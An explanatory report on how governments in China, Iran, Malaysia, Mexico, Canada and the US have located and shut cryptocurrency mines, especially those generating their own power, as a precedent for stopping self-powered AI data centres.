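# How states have shut down cryptocurrency mines that generate their own power, and what that shows about self-powered computing

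## What does it mean for a computing site to supply its own power?

Cryptocurrency mining earns digital money, chiefly bitcoin, by running computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. A large mine is a warehouse or a row of shipping containers full of these machines, and it can use as much electricity as a town. Over the past decade, authorities in China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Abkhazia, Canada and the United States have ordered mines to close, cut their power or seized their equipment. Some of these mines took electricity straight from a dam or burned gas in their own generators, so a utility could not simply switch them off. Action against these mines is the closest precedent for stopping self-powered compute, meaning any large computing site that can run without the public grid (the shared network of power lines run by a utility or the state). Some AI data centres can now do this too.

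### How mining works and why it chases cheap power

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts, so thousands of computers each hold a copy of the ledger. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add the next batch of transactions, called a "block". To compete, a machine combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs them through a formula whose output looks random and which nobody can run backwards. If the output falls below a set target, the block is valid; otherwise the machine changes the number and tries again, many trillions of times a second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of 49 mining firms, compares this to a lottery in which miners print their own tickets. The method is called proof of work, and the number of guesses per second is the hashrate.

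The winner receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus fees. The software makes the puzzle harder when more machines join, so blocks keep arriving at the same pace, according to *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Extra machines therefore split the same reward more ways, and when a state shuts a mine, the mine's share goes to miners elsewhere.

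A site with 1,400 mining machines, each drawing 3.5 kilowatts, would need 4.9 megawatts for the machines and about 5 in total with fans and network equipment. (Two models that the Congressional Research Service lists draw 3.3 and 5.3 kilowatts.) If each machine makes 126 trillion guesses a second, like the smaller of those two models, the site would make roughly one in every 5,100 guesses on a network running at 900 quintillion guesses a second. The research firm Four Pillars (2026) reported about that level after August 2026. On its own, the site would win a block about every 35 days. Most miners can't wait that long for income, so they join a mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and shares out the reward.

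The site's share comes to about 0.09 bitcoin a day, or about $6,300 at the March 2026 price, excluding fees. It uses 120 megawatt-hours a day, which costs $5,400 at $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price that firms reported to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. At $55, electricity alone would cost more than the site earns. Newer machines would do better, but electricity made up more than 80% of cash running costs across the surveyed firms. Margins have since shrunk further, and Four Pillars found that the major listed mining companies all made net losses in the second quarter of 2026.

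So miners go where power is cheap, and few things limit where they can set up. They have no local customers to serve. Their machines can be shipped in containers and, as The Energy Mag notes in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), work in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), describes miners locating near underused power plants and large dams, connecting directly to a generator, or setting up at wells with waste gas. Politics can also make power cheap. According to *The Other Bitcoin Boom* (2024), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mines in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, paid as little as half a cent per kilowatt-hour for hydropower and imported Russian electricity. At that rate, the example site's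 daily bill would be $600.

### Four supply arrangements

A miner that takes power over the public grid is a **grid customer**, even if it has a contract with a particular dam or wind farm. *Off-Grid Energy for Bitcoin Mines in Alberta* (Bankes, 2021) explains that such a contract is financial. The generator sells into the common pool, the miner draws from it, and the two settle the difference between the pool price and their agreed price. A mine that advertises itself as hydropowered may therefore be an ordinary grid customer.

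Under **direct supply**, a nearby power station sells electricity to the mine over a private line that bypasses the public grid, as some hydropower stations in Sichuan did. A mine **behind the meter** sits at a power plant that has a grid connection and uses the plant's electricity before it reaches the grid. EIA tracked five small American plants of this kind, in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, whose combined output rose sharply after miners moved in during 2021. The two categories overlap, and a Pennsylvania mine that draws on the nuclear plant next door could fit either.

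An **islanded** site has its own generators and no grid connection. Many of these sites run on flare gas, which comes up with oil and would otherwise be burned off by the producer because no pipeline takes it away. Bankes notes that generating off-grid also appeals to miners because they pay no share of the cost of transmission and distribution lines.

Each arrangement leaves officials a different set of things to act on.

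| | Grid customer | Direct supply | Behind the meter | Islanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility's switch** | Stops the site | No utility line to cut | Cuts the plant off from the grid; the mine may keep running | No utility line to cut |
| **Power station** | Serves everyone, so closing it is too blunt | An order to stop selling ends the supply | Mine stops when the plant stops; one company may own both | None apart from the site's own generators |
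| **Fuel** | Too blunt, for the same reason | None to cut at a dam; possible at a gas or coal plant | Pipeline or deliveries to the plant | Well, pipeline or deliveries to the site |
| **Generator** | None, or backup only | Belongs to the station | May need an air permit, the official permission to run polluting equipment | May need permits; officials can also seal or remove it |

Whether a mine buys its power or owns the plant matters as much as the hardware. A hydropower station that supplies a mine directly could lose its licence and other business, so ordering the station to cut off the mine may be enough to shut it down. A miner that owns its power plant has no outside supplier for the regulator to order.

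A state can also act in three ways that don't depend on the power supply. The first is to target the machines. Seizing them requires entering the site and bringing many lorries, but the effect lasts, whereas a miner who loses only the power can move the machines and start again elsewhere. Manufacturers might also be able to disable machines remotely. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2017 the firmware of Bitmain, the dominant manufacturer, turned out to contain a backdoor through which someone could shut machines down. Bitmain issued a fix that year, and another in 2019 after a second vulnerability was discovered.

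Cutting the network link also stops a mine from earning, since the machines must receive work from a pool and send back results. This works only if officials control every connection the site could use. A remote site can use a satellite dish, as did the one in Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid*, whose operators had tapped hydroelectric power.

A state can still fine or prosecute the owner, or forbid the owner to hold the site. In May 2024 President Biden blocked MineOne, a company with majority Chinese ownership, from buying land and developing a mine near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The order was based on foreign ownership, foreign equipment and the location, according to the Congressional Research Service, and did not depend on where the mine got its electricity.

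### How much gas an islanded site needs

Suppose the 5-megawatt site above burns natural gas in its own generators, which turn an assumed 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The heat content of the gas is 39 megajoules per cubic metre, the figure the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses.

1. Electricity needed: 1,400 × 3.5 kW = 4,900 kW, or about 5 MW with fans and network equipment.
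2. Fuel burned: 5 MW ÷ 0.35 = 14.3 MW.
3. Energy per day: 14.3 megajoules a second × 86,400 seconds = 1.23 million megajoules.
4. Gas per day: 1.23 million ÷ 39 = about 31,600 cubic metres, or 1.1 million cubic feet.

More efficient engines need only a little less gas. At the 44% efficiency that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes in its estimates, the site still burns about 890,000 cubic feet a day.

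At ordinary pressure, 31,600 cubic metres of gas would fill a dozen Olympic swimming pools. A miner can't easily stockpile that much, so it needs a continuous supply from a well or pipeline. An off-grid site therefore still depends on its fuel supplier, and whoever controls the valve can shut it down. With flare gas, the supplier is usually an oil producer, which is unlikely to close the valve unasked because the mine uses its waste gas. But a regulator could press the producer to close it, and the producer has far more at stake in its oil than in the mine.

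### What the state is trying to achieve

Whether officials will use any of these powers against a self-powered site depends on what they want.

Governments that restrict mining often want to protect a grid that is short of electricity. The Congressional Research Service traces restrictions in Iran and Kazakhstan to worries about power reliability. In October 2025, British Columbia moved to make permanent a ban dating from December 2022, to keep scarce power for other industries. Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025) describes it as a ban on new mining projects. Daily Hive's *BC Hydro permanently bans cryptocurrency mining to protect power supply* (2025) says more precisely that it bans new mining connections to the grid of BC Hydro, the provincial utility. By that description, the ban does not cover a miner with its own gas well and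 generator. Under a policy with this aim, a site that generates its own power is exempt, and generating power on site can even become a requirement. The PRICE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require data centres above 50 megawatts to have enough generation on site to cover all their needs.

Self-powered mines could lose their exemption in a severe shortage if officials decide that they are taking electricity or fuel from everyone else. A dam that sells to a mine over a private line could sell to the grid instead if it had the wires, and gas burned at a mine may be gas that a public power station lacks. The clearest exception is a mine running on gas that would otherwise be flared at a remote well.

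A mine that generates its own power is more exposed to complaints about pollution and noise. A mine on the grid has noisy fans, but its emissions occur at someone else's power station, whereas a mine with its own engines produces exhaust near its neighbours. That is how a noise complaint in Alberta led to an order to shut down gas generators. New York's 2022 law was aimed narrowly at mines' own generation. The Congressional Research Service summarises it as a two-year block on permits for new mines, but the statute itself, the New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*, concerns air permits for power plants that burn carbon-based fuel and supply proof-of-work mines behind the meter. Miners who bought power from the grid could carry on.

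A state may also want to end mining altogether, as China did in 2021. In that case, generating its own power does not protect a mine, and the power source matters only for working out how to enforce the ban. Such a ban can drive much of the mining out of a country without reducing the world total. EIA cites estimates that the American share of bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later, as operators left China. Some operators stayed, and an index cited by the Congressional Research Service still placed 21% of mining in China in December 2021.

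### Why the evidence on self-powered sites is thin

Most of the mines that police have raided around the world drew power from the public grid, and many were stealing it. In a typical case from July 2026, the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, reported that police in the Tver region had found 68 mining machines in a former sawmill, wired to the grid in a way that bypassed the meter (*В Тверской области вместо пилорамы работала нелегальная майнинговая ферма*, 2026). The police put the utility's loss at 4.7 million roubles.

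Malaysia has done the same on a far larger scale. Its deputy home minister told parliament that the authorities had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That campaign was also about stolen electricity. The raids averaged 25 machines each, a load of under 90 kilowatts, whereas the islanded site in the example has 1,400 machines. When miners steal electricity, the police also have a crime to charge and a utility eager to help, which they lack when a miner burns gas he has paid for.

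Self-powered mines are also less common than grid-connected ones. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 26% of firms used some off-grid power, but it supplied only 8.1% of the electricity, or about 1.23 gigawatts when scaled up to the whole Bitcoin network. Flare gas and similar stranded gas accounted for 507 megawatts. The share can be higher locally. Of the 7.7 terawatt-hours a year that 11 mining operators in New York could use, the Congressional Research Service attributes 1.6 to on-site generators. The Cambridge survey leans towards American companies willing to answer questions, and it provides little information about operators in hiding. Thousands of raids on grid-connected mines therefore reveal a good deal about catching electricity thieves but much less about sites that generate their own power, for which there are only a handful of recorded cases.

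## How can officials find a mine that has no electricity meter?

Officials have found most illegal mines by tracking electricity use. A utility can compare the power it sends into a district with the power its customers pay for, and a large gap suggests theft. A mine that makes its own power leaves no such gap, so officials have to find it through its heat, noise, internet connection, fuel, equipment or permits, or through people who know about it.

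### Following the electricity

Utilities look for theft by comparing meter readings. One meter at a transformer records all the electricity that flows to a group of buildings, and the customers' meters should add up to the same amount, apart from small losses in the wires. If someone runs 25 mining machines on a line that bypasses the customer's meter, the readings differ by about 88 kilowatts day and night, or 63,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Miners who pay for their power also stand out in billing records, because their load barely changes between noon and midnight, while a shop's falls when it closes. Their constant demand can also overload a local transformer, which the utility's engineers then come to inspect.

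Malaysia found the 75,578 machines it seized through this kind of search. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* reports that the national utility detected 610 cases of electricity theft tied to mining in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. The energy ministry linked about 14,000 illegal sites to losses of roughly $1.1 billion over five years, or nearly $80,000 a site, which is enough for a utility to notice. The authorities now use intelligence to pick high-risk areas before they raid. In the southern state of Johor, 71 machines in four rented premises had been running for about a month when police arrived in July 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). Police made only 629 arrests during the campaign, and the deputy minister gave parliament his figures in reply to a question about why prosecutions were so rare.

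A state that sells miners their power hardly needs to search for them, because it already has a list of its customers. Laos ran a programme to supply miners, then announced that it would end the programme and probably stop deliveries by early 2026, the German broadcaster DW reported.

These methods lose their grip as a mine moves away from the public grid. Under direct supply, the utility sees nothing, but the power station's records show electricity that it generated and did not deliver to the grid. Behind the meter, the plant's reported output can give the mine away, as it did at the five American plants that EIA tracked. An islanded site leaves the utility with no data of any kind. Taking the 5-megawatt example site off the grid changes the other trails too, and some of them get stronger:

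| Trail | On the public grid | Islanded, burning gas |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | Meter, transformer and bills | None |
| **Heat released at the site** | About 5 MW | About 14.3 MW |
| **Noise** | Cooling fans | Cooling fans and engines |
| **Internet** | Constant contact with a mining pool | The same |
| **Fuel** | None | About 31,600 cubic metres of gas a day |
| **Paperwork** | Electricity contract | Gas contract, and often an air permit |

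### The Mexican mine wired into a dam

Mexican authorities used both kinds of evidence in a raid in September 2026. Federal and state officers broke up a mine near the Nuevo Necaxa hydropower dam in Tlaola, a remote mountain municipality in Puebla state. Mexico News Daily's *Authorities seize 300 computers from cryptomining farm siphoning power from Puebla grid* reports that they seized about 300 machines, as well as transformers and satellite internet antennas. The state's security minister, Francisco Sánchez, said his officers had been watching the area because of the dam, and that a large power-line connection helped them locate the mine.

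Noise also played a part. Sánchez told reporters that mining's heavy power use and noise drive operators to remote places, and that this had alerted the authorities, according to unomasuno's *Desmantelan en Puebla una granja de criptomonedas conectada ilegalmente a una presa* (2026). Kalaycı (2026) reports in *Meksika Dağlarındaki Kripto Madeni, Kartel Finansmanını Gündeme Getiriyor* that two residents of neighbouring communities said the machines could be heard a kilometre away.

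unomasuno describes an illegal connection to the dam itself, whereas Kalaycı writes that investigators were still trying to establish whether the mine had stolen power from the nearby hydropower plant. If the line did run to the plant, the mine was drawing power directly from it without permission. In either case, the mine depended on someone else's electricity, and the line that carried it was one of the clues. A mine with its own gas engines would have had no such line, but it would have been louder.

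The authorities also misjudged the mine's size until they searched it. *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) reports that the search on 11 September found 1,032 machines, and *Delincuencia pasa del huachicol a las criptomonedas en Sierra Norte de Puebla* (Flores, 2026) reports more than a thousand. The type of machine affects the power draw even more than the number does. Early reports mentioned graphics cards, and 300 of those at 250 watts each would use only 75 kilowatts. If the 1,032 machines were purpose-built for mining and drew 3.5 kilowatts each, the load was 3.6 megawatts, not far below that of the example site.

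### Heat

In November 2026, drones with thermal cameras led officials to a second mine about 4 kilometres from the first. Its heat pattern matched the first mine's, according to Novedades de Tabasco's *Cae segunda criptogranja ilegal en Puebla gracias a drones térmicos* (2026). This mine was small, with 100 graphics cards in 50 mining boxes. At 250 watts a card, they gave off about 25 kilowatts of heat, as much as a dozen electric heaters. Aristegui Noticias cites local reports that the mine's transformer took power straight from the public grid without a meter, so officials had no meter readings to check.

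The example islanded site releases 14.3 megawatts of heat, over 500 times as much as the second Mexican mine, because all the energy in the gas it burns ends up in the surroundings. The engines release 9.3 megawatts through their exhaust and radiators. They turn the other 5 megawatts into electricity, which becomes heat inside the machines because computing stores no energy, and fans blow that heat outdoors. A grid-connected site of the same size would release only 5 megawatts, because the waste heat from generating its power escapes at a power station elsewhere.

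A thermal camera picks up only part of this heat directly, because it records infrared radiation from surfaces, and most of the heat leaves in moving air, which is largely transparent to the camera. The fans must move about 275 cubic metres of air a second to carry away 5 megawatts if the air warms by 15°C. That air is only mildly warm and soon mixes with the air around it. The exhaust pipes, at several hundred degrees, are far easier to see, as are the radiators and vents. A low-flying drone can pick out each of these.

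Satellites cover more ground in less detail. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites record squares 100 metres across. Midday sun can deliver about 10 megawatts to a square that size, so the example site's heat would not stand out much by day, especially since most of that heat drifts away. Night images give better contrast, and a series of them can show that a place stays warm for months.

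Imaging can therefore show whether something hot is running at a site, whether it runs day and night, and roughly how many engines are at work. Campaigners used it this way on the gas turbines at one of the AI company xAI's data centres. But imaging can't show what the electricity is for. A compressor station in a gas field also runs hot engines around the clock, and may look much like a mine in an image. It's also hard to work out megawatts from an image, because the result depends on assumptions about wind, surfaces and airflow.

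The drone search in Mexico was also easy because investigators already knew the district and what a mine there looked like from the air. Novedades de Tabasco puts the two mines 4.3 kilometres apart, and a circle with that radius covers 58 square kilometres, or about one six-hundredth of Puebla state. Searching a whole country by drone would be much harder, so thermal flights work best once some other clue has narrowed the area.

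### Noise and informants

Noise can reveal a mine at no cost to the state if anyone lives nearby. Mining machines need strong airflow, and large sites run thousands of fans. The Texas Observer describes proposed mines of up to 300 megawatts, with as many as 100,000 computers and enormous, noisy fans. An off-grid site also has engines that run day and night. Sound from a single source drops by about 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, so a site that measures 70 decibels at 100 metres would still measure around 50 at a kilometre, which is easy to hear on a quiet rural night. In Alberta, neighbours' noise complaints brought a gas-powered mine to the regulator's attention.

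This method works only if someone is close enough to hear the mine. The first Mexican mine stood beside a little-used gravel road, where few people had reason to come within earshot, according to Cyprus Mail's *Hidden crypto farm in Mexican mountains puts spotlight on cartel funding* (2026). A mine at a remote oil well may have nobody nearby except the well's own crew.

Iran's energy ministry offered 1 million toman, about $24, for a report of illegal mining equipment, according to Traders Union's *Iran launches nationwide raids to protect power grid from miners*. In Tehran province alone, the authorities closed 104 unlicensed sites and confiscated over 1,400 machines, an average of 13 or 14 a site. At 3.5 kilowatts each, the machines would have drawn about 5 megawatts, roughly as much as the single example site. That is about a third of one per cent of the 1,400 megawatts that officials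 believed unlicensed miners were using nationwide.

The figures do not include how many of those sites were found through the reward, and they mostly cover mines on subsidised grid power. But a tip works just as well against a site with no meter. An islanded mine may have more potential informants, because it needs people to supply its gas and service its engines as well as look after the machines. A passer-by might report a noisy building for $24, but the example site takes in about $6,300 a day, so its owner could easily pay an employee or a fuel supplier more than the reward to stay quiet. A reward meant for insiders would have to be much larger.

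### Traffic to mining pools

The constant exchange of data between a mine and its pool can also reveal the mine. To connect, a machine first sends a request over the network for the numerical address that matches the pool's name. A network operator with a list of pools' names and addresses can search its records for customers who look them up or connect to them.

Keeping the list current is the hard part. *Mining Trojan Monitoring of CERNET*, a project of NISL, a security laboratory at Tsinghua University, maintains a list for the network that links China's universities and updates it daily. The project started with pool addresses that security companies extracted from malicious mining software, and it adds more from large-scale records of domain name lookups.

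Chinese authorities widely adopted the method in 2021 to find miners who had stayed after that summer's closures. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) reports that state agencies and state-owned companies searched for abnormal power use while also tracing internet addresses. In November, the national planning agency told every province to set up monitoring and to deal severely with mining in state institutions' computer rooms, according to a prevention guide from Guangdong's higher-education association.

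The telecoms regulator in Jiangsu, a coastal province of about 85 million people, published unusually detailed results. *Jiangsu China Campaigns Against Crypto Mining* (2021) reports that the regulator found 4,502 internet addresses taking part in mining. Their traffic with pools came to 136.77 megabits a second, and the regulator put their electricity use at 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day.

Each address averaged about 30 kilobits a second, less than a voice call, so a scan can pick out a miner by where its traffic goes but hardly by its volume. The miners' electricity use works out at 10.8 megawatts for the whole province, or 2.4 kilowatts an address. Two sites like the 5-megawatt example would use nearly as much as that total, yet each could appear in a scan as a single address if all its machines shared one connection. The number of addresses is therefore a poor measure of the amount of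 mining.

The regulator's electricity figure is uncertain because the scan detected connections, and the regulator had to estimate how much power the machines behind them used. The regulator put the combined hashrate at more than 10 petahashes (10 quadrillion guesses) a second. About 80 of the example site's machines could do that on 6,700 kilowatt-hours a day, a fortieth of the regulator's figure. Much of the mining may have used far less efficient equipment, such as ordinary computers, or produced other currencies whose guesses aren't comparable with bitcoin's.

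National counts vary even more. The security company Qihoo 360 built a monitoring system for the government that reported the IP address, location and network type of each suspected miner. It detected an average of 109,000 active addresses a day in November 2021, according to *China's Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021). Statista's *Number of monthly active mining host IPs in China* gives 4.7 million for the end of that year, but notes that one operation can appear under several addresses and that about a fifth of the addresses were outside China. A monthly total will also exceed a daily average because many internet customers' addresses change.

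The scans led officials to miners. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) describes an investigation by Zhejiang province's internet regulator into mining at government and Communist Party offices, state companies and universities. That investigation and similar checks in Jiangsu found hundreds of miners using public institutions' electricity, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). These miners were on the grid and on ordinary Chinese networks. The same technique should work on a self-powered mine, because generating its own electricity doesn't change its internet traffic, but only if that traffic crosses a network the authorities can inspect. Both Mexican mines had satellite equipment, and a provincial telecoms regulator may be unable to inspect a satellite link.

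### Records of equipment, fuel and permits

Buying and importing a mine's equipment also creates records before mining begins. The 1,400 machines in the example weigh some 20 tonnes and would usually arrive through customs, since a few manufacturers, mostly Chinese, make nearly all mining machines. Officials can use customs declarations and sales records to learn how many machines have entered a country and who first bought them. These records are less useful for locating a mine, because owners resell and move machines. Large gas engines are easier to trace because they are heavy, few companies make them, and the people who regularly service them know where they are.

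Fuel use may leave the best record of a mine that has no electricity meter. The site will usually have a gas meter, because the seller charges for the gas. Even where an oil producer gives waste gas away, many regulators require the producer to report how much gas its wells yield and how much it sells, burns off or uses on site. A mine's use of 31,600 cubic metres a day should appear in those figures. Satellites offer a rough check, because they can measure gas flares. If a flare shrinks and no new pipeline explains it, the regulator has reason to ask the producer where the gas is going, though the well may just be running dry.

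Miners who operate openly often disclose their sites. An application for an air permit typically states the location, the fuel and the size of the engines, and listed companies tell investors where their mines are and how much power they use. But these records rely on operators to describe their business truthfully. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* that some Chinese mining projects had passed themselves off as data centres or cloud computing. Permit files and company reports can help officials list lawful self-powered mines, but may miss the operators they most want to find.

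### Asking the miners

In early 2024, the United States tried to make mining companies report their electricity use. The EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, had listed 137 mining facilities from public sources but had no reliable figures for their consumption. In January it obtained emergency approval from the White House budget office for a compulsory six-month survey of 82 mining companies. The agency wanted to learn how fast the industry's demand was growing, where it was growing, and which sources of electricity met it. The answers would have covered on-site generation, which doesn't appear in a utility's records.

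To justify the emergency procedure, EIA cited a sharp rise in the bitcoin price, which encourages more mining, and a cold spell that was straining the grid. On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a large mining company, sued in a federal court in Texas. They argued that there was no emergency and that EIA had skipped the public consultation that federal law requires before a mandatory survey. Judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the survey the next day. On 1 March EIA agreed to drop it, destroy the answers it had already received, and allow 60 days for public comment on any new proposal.

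The case was about procedure, and the court never ruled that the government may not ask such questions. The agreement left EIA free to try again through the ordinary process, which takes months and lets companies object before the questions go out. That delay matters little for annual statistics, but it would be a serious problem for a government that needed to locate all its large computing sites quickly. A survey also reaches only the companies already on the agency's list, so it can show how a known mine gets its power but can't find an unknown one.

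Shanghai faced fewer obstacles when it made a similar request in June 2022. The city's economy and informatisation commission (2022) and its planning agency told every data-centre operator to check its own sites and its customers for mining, stop any that it found, and return a signed pledge by 25 June. The city would enter the pledges in its public credit records, and operators who broke them would face a worse credit standing and higher electricity prices. The credit penalty could hurt any company that does business in Shanghai, but higher electricity prices would not affect a data centre that generated all its own power.

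## How did China shut mines that bought power straight from hydropower stations?

In the mountains of southwest China, many miners bought electricity directly from small hydropower stations over private lines. To stop such a mine, officials had to make the station's owner stop selling to it, and the provinces of Sichuan and Yunnan both took steps to do that in June 2021. Most of the mines listed in Sichuan's better-known order were ordinary grid customers. Yunnan targeted private deals with power stations, so its campaign is the closest China came to acting against self-powered computing.

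### Why hydropower stations sold to miners

A station owner could earn more by selling power to a miner than to the grid. Zhang Huifu, who owned a 9,000-kilowatt station in Sichuan, told Yicai Global in July 2021 that the grid company paid 0.26 yuan (4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and miners paid 0.32. At those prices, the 5-megawatt example site, which would use 120,000 kilowatt-hours a day, would bring the owner 7,200 yuan ($1,100) a day more than the grid would. Miners also benefited from direct deals because they didn't have to share profits with the grid company and the local government, according to The Block's *Here's what Yunnan is actually doing with bitcoin mining*.

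In the rainy season, hydropower stations could generate more power than the grid could use. Yicai Global reports that the water Chinese stations released unused in 2020 could have generated 30.1 billion kilowatt-hours. Miners would buy some of this surplus, but in the dry winter the same deals could leave residents short of power.

In 2017, the State Grid branch in Danba, a county in western Sichuan, circulated an emergency notice that called mining illegal and threatened to punish power stations that supplied it. State Grid is the state-owned company that runs most of China's public grid. Caixin Global's *Electric Company in Sichuan Denies Ban on Bitcoin Mining* (2017) reports that six of the nine small hydropower stations on the branch's network were powering mines, although they had agreed to serve residents first. An executive soon backed away from calling mining illegal, telling Caixin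 that a company had no authority to decide that.

The notice also covered only stations with a grid connection. Yicai Global reported that miners were already thinking of moving to small off-grid stations in Sichuan, or north to Inner Mongolia or Xinjiang.

Sichuan's government later tried to draw miners onto the grid. It created industrial zones where approved mines could buy surplus hydropower through the grid if they registered and paid a premium, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The zones were meant partly to compete with private deals. Yunnan was stricter. Officials there ordered 64 unauthorised mines to close, apparently in 2020, citing tax evasion and safety risks that included the wiring between mines and hydropower stations, according to CoinGeek.

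### How the ban spread from Beijing to the provinces

The national campaign began partly because the authorities had concluded that cryptocurrency mining was driving up illicit and dangerous coal extraction, according to Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021). In April 2021, a coal mine in Xinjiang flooded, which cut the power underground and trapped 21 workers. Global hashrate fell by more than a third over the next few days, according to 雷慢's *比特币终究是一种化石能源的产物* (2021).

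On 21 May, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, resolved to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", as the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies* translates it. The Chinese wording, 打击比特币挖矿和交易行为, sets no deadline or penalty and does not mention electricity, so the provinces had to work out how to carry out the crackdown.

Inner Mongolia had started earlier, with a notice on 9 March that set an April deadline for closing existing mines and ruled out new ones to meet the region's energy-saving targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). In late May, just after opening a platform where the public could report mines, it proposed tough penalties (Carbon Brief, *China Briefing, 27 May 2021*, 2021).

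On 9 June, a prefecture in Xinjiang told the officials who ran the Zhundong industrial park to close the mines there by 2 p.m. the same day. Qinghai province issued a closure order within hours, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Mines in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia ran largely on coal power, and these accounts do not show how much of it came over the public grid. The park officials could close a mine regardless of where its power came from.

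Yunnan followed within days by ordering inspections of mines' power supply. Miners still hoped Sichuan would be lenient because its hydropower added little to emissions. Sichuan officials had told them they could stay until September to use up the summer's surplus hydropower, according to the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown*. But on 18 June the province ordered 26 mines to shut down within two days.

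### The Sichuan notice of 18 June

Two provincial bodies, the Sichuan Development and Reform Commission and the Sichuan Energy Bureau, jointly issued the Sichuan notice. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) names both, as does the state tabloid Global Times, whose account appears in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. Barrett's *China is rationing hydropower* (2021) instead attributes the notice to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency.

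The notice supports this. In CoinDesk's full translation, it cites a meeting of the provincial government and is addressed only to local governments and electricity companies in Sichuan. The confusion probably arose because CoinDesk calls the provincial commission a branch of the NDRC and then uses the national agency's initials for it.

The notice contains three orders to different groups:

| Order | Who had to act | Mines within reach | Deadline |
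|---|---|---|---|
| **Close 26 listed projects** | Local governments, helped by State Grid and a provincial energy company | Mines that State Grid had already reported | 20 June |
| **Inspect customers and cut off any mine** | State-owned electricity companies | Other mines that buy from those companies | Cut off at once; report by 25 June |
| **Search the area and close any mine** | Local governments | All remaining mines, including those on private stations | Close at once; report by 25 June |

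Local governments also had to stop approving new mines, and the provincial commission would monitor the listed sites' electricity use and report on it daily.

The 26 projects were in 15 counties with plentiful hydropower. Caixin Global's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that most had started between 2018 and 2021. The Block found that most had permission to operate in the special hydropower zones, where they bought electricity from the state-owned grid. They were the easiest mines in the province to close, because the government already had their names and State Grid could cut off their power. Miners outside the zones who had made private deals were not on the list.

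The order to inspect customers didn't cover those private deals either, because it went to state-owned companies. The owner of a small private station received no instruction from the province until local officials found the mine. The Block noted at the time that the measures might be less effective against mines on small private stations.

The province enforced the notice quickly where it could. Chinese media reported that power to mines across Sichuan stopped at midnight on 20 June. A former miner told AFP that working groups had come to check that the machines had been switched off and removed, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Without these checks, the miners could have moved the machines to a private station in the next valley. Finding the remaining mines was expected to take longer. The city of Ya'an promised the province that it would eliminate mining within a year, Caixin Global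 reports.

### Yunnan orders the power stations to stop

Yunnan's order first became public through a screenshot. On 11 June, two crypto news sites cited it in reporting that the province was banning mining, then withdrew the story because the document looked fake. But the province's energy regulator confirmed by telephone that it had ordered inspections of miners' power use, according to Forkast's *Chinese province of Yunnan puts crypto mining under the microscope*.

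The regulator had told local energy departments to inspect every mine by the end of June and to close or "rectify" any that used unauthorised hydropower, including power that a station sold directly without paying the government its share. A mine could apparently stay open by moving to the public grid. Barrett (2021), in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*, points out that this would raise miners' costs and make a later ban easier to enforce, because officials could cut off the mines through the grid.

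Ordering the power station to stop works because a private line also has a switch at the station's end. When the operator opens it, the mine loses power at once, without a utility's help. The owner also has good reason to obey. Zhang had paid 80 million yuan ($12.4 million) for his station and couldn't move it. Selling to the 5-megawatt example site all year would earn him at most 2.6 million yuan more than selling to the grid. An owner with a grid connection can also go back to selling to the grid. A station without one may lose nearly all its income when it cuts off the miner, so its owner has much more reason to keep supplying the miner in secret.

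In August, Yingjiang county in Yunnan went further and told its townships to notify every hydropower station in their area to stop supplying mines. The stations also had to remove mining machines from their premises by 24 August and dismantle the buildings that housed them. If they refused, the county would tear down the buildings and report the stations to the energy regulator, according to BeInCrypto's *Yunnan Province Cuts Off Hydropower to Illegal Crypto Mining*. ForkLog gives the same deadline and adds that law enforcement would oversee the work. Some of these mines evidently stood on the stations' own land, and station owners may have run some of them. Those owners could have switched the mines back on once the inspectors left, so it made sense to remove the machines and buildings too.

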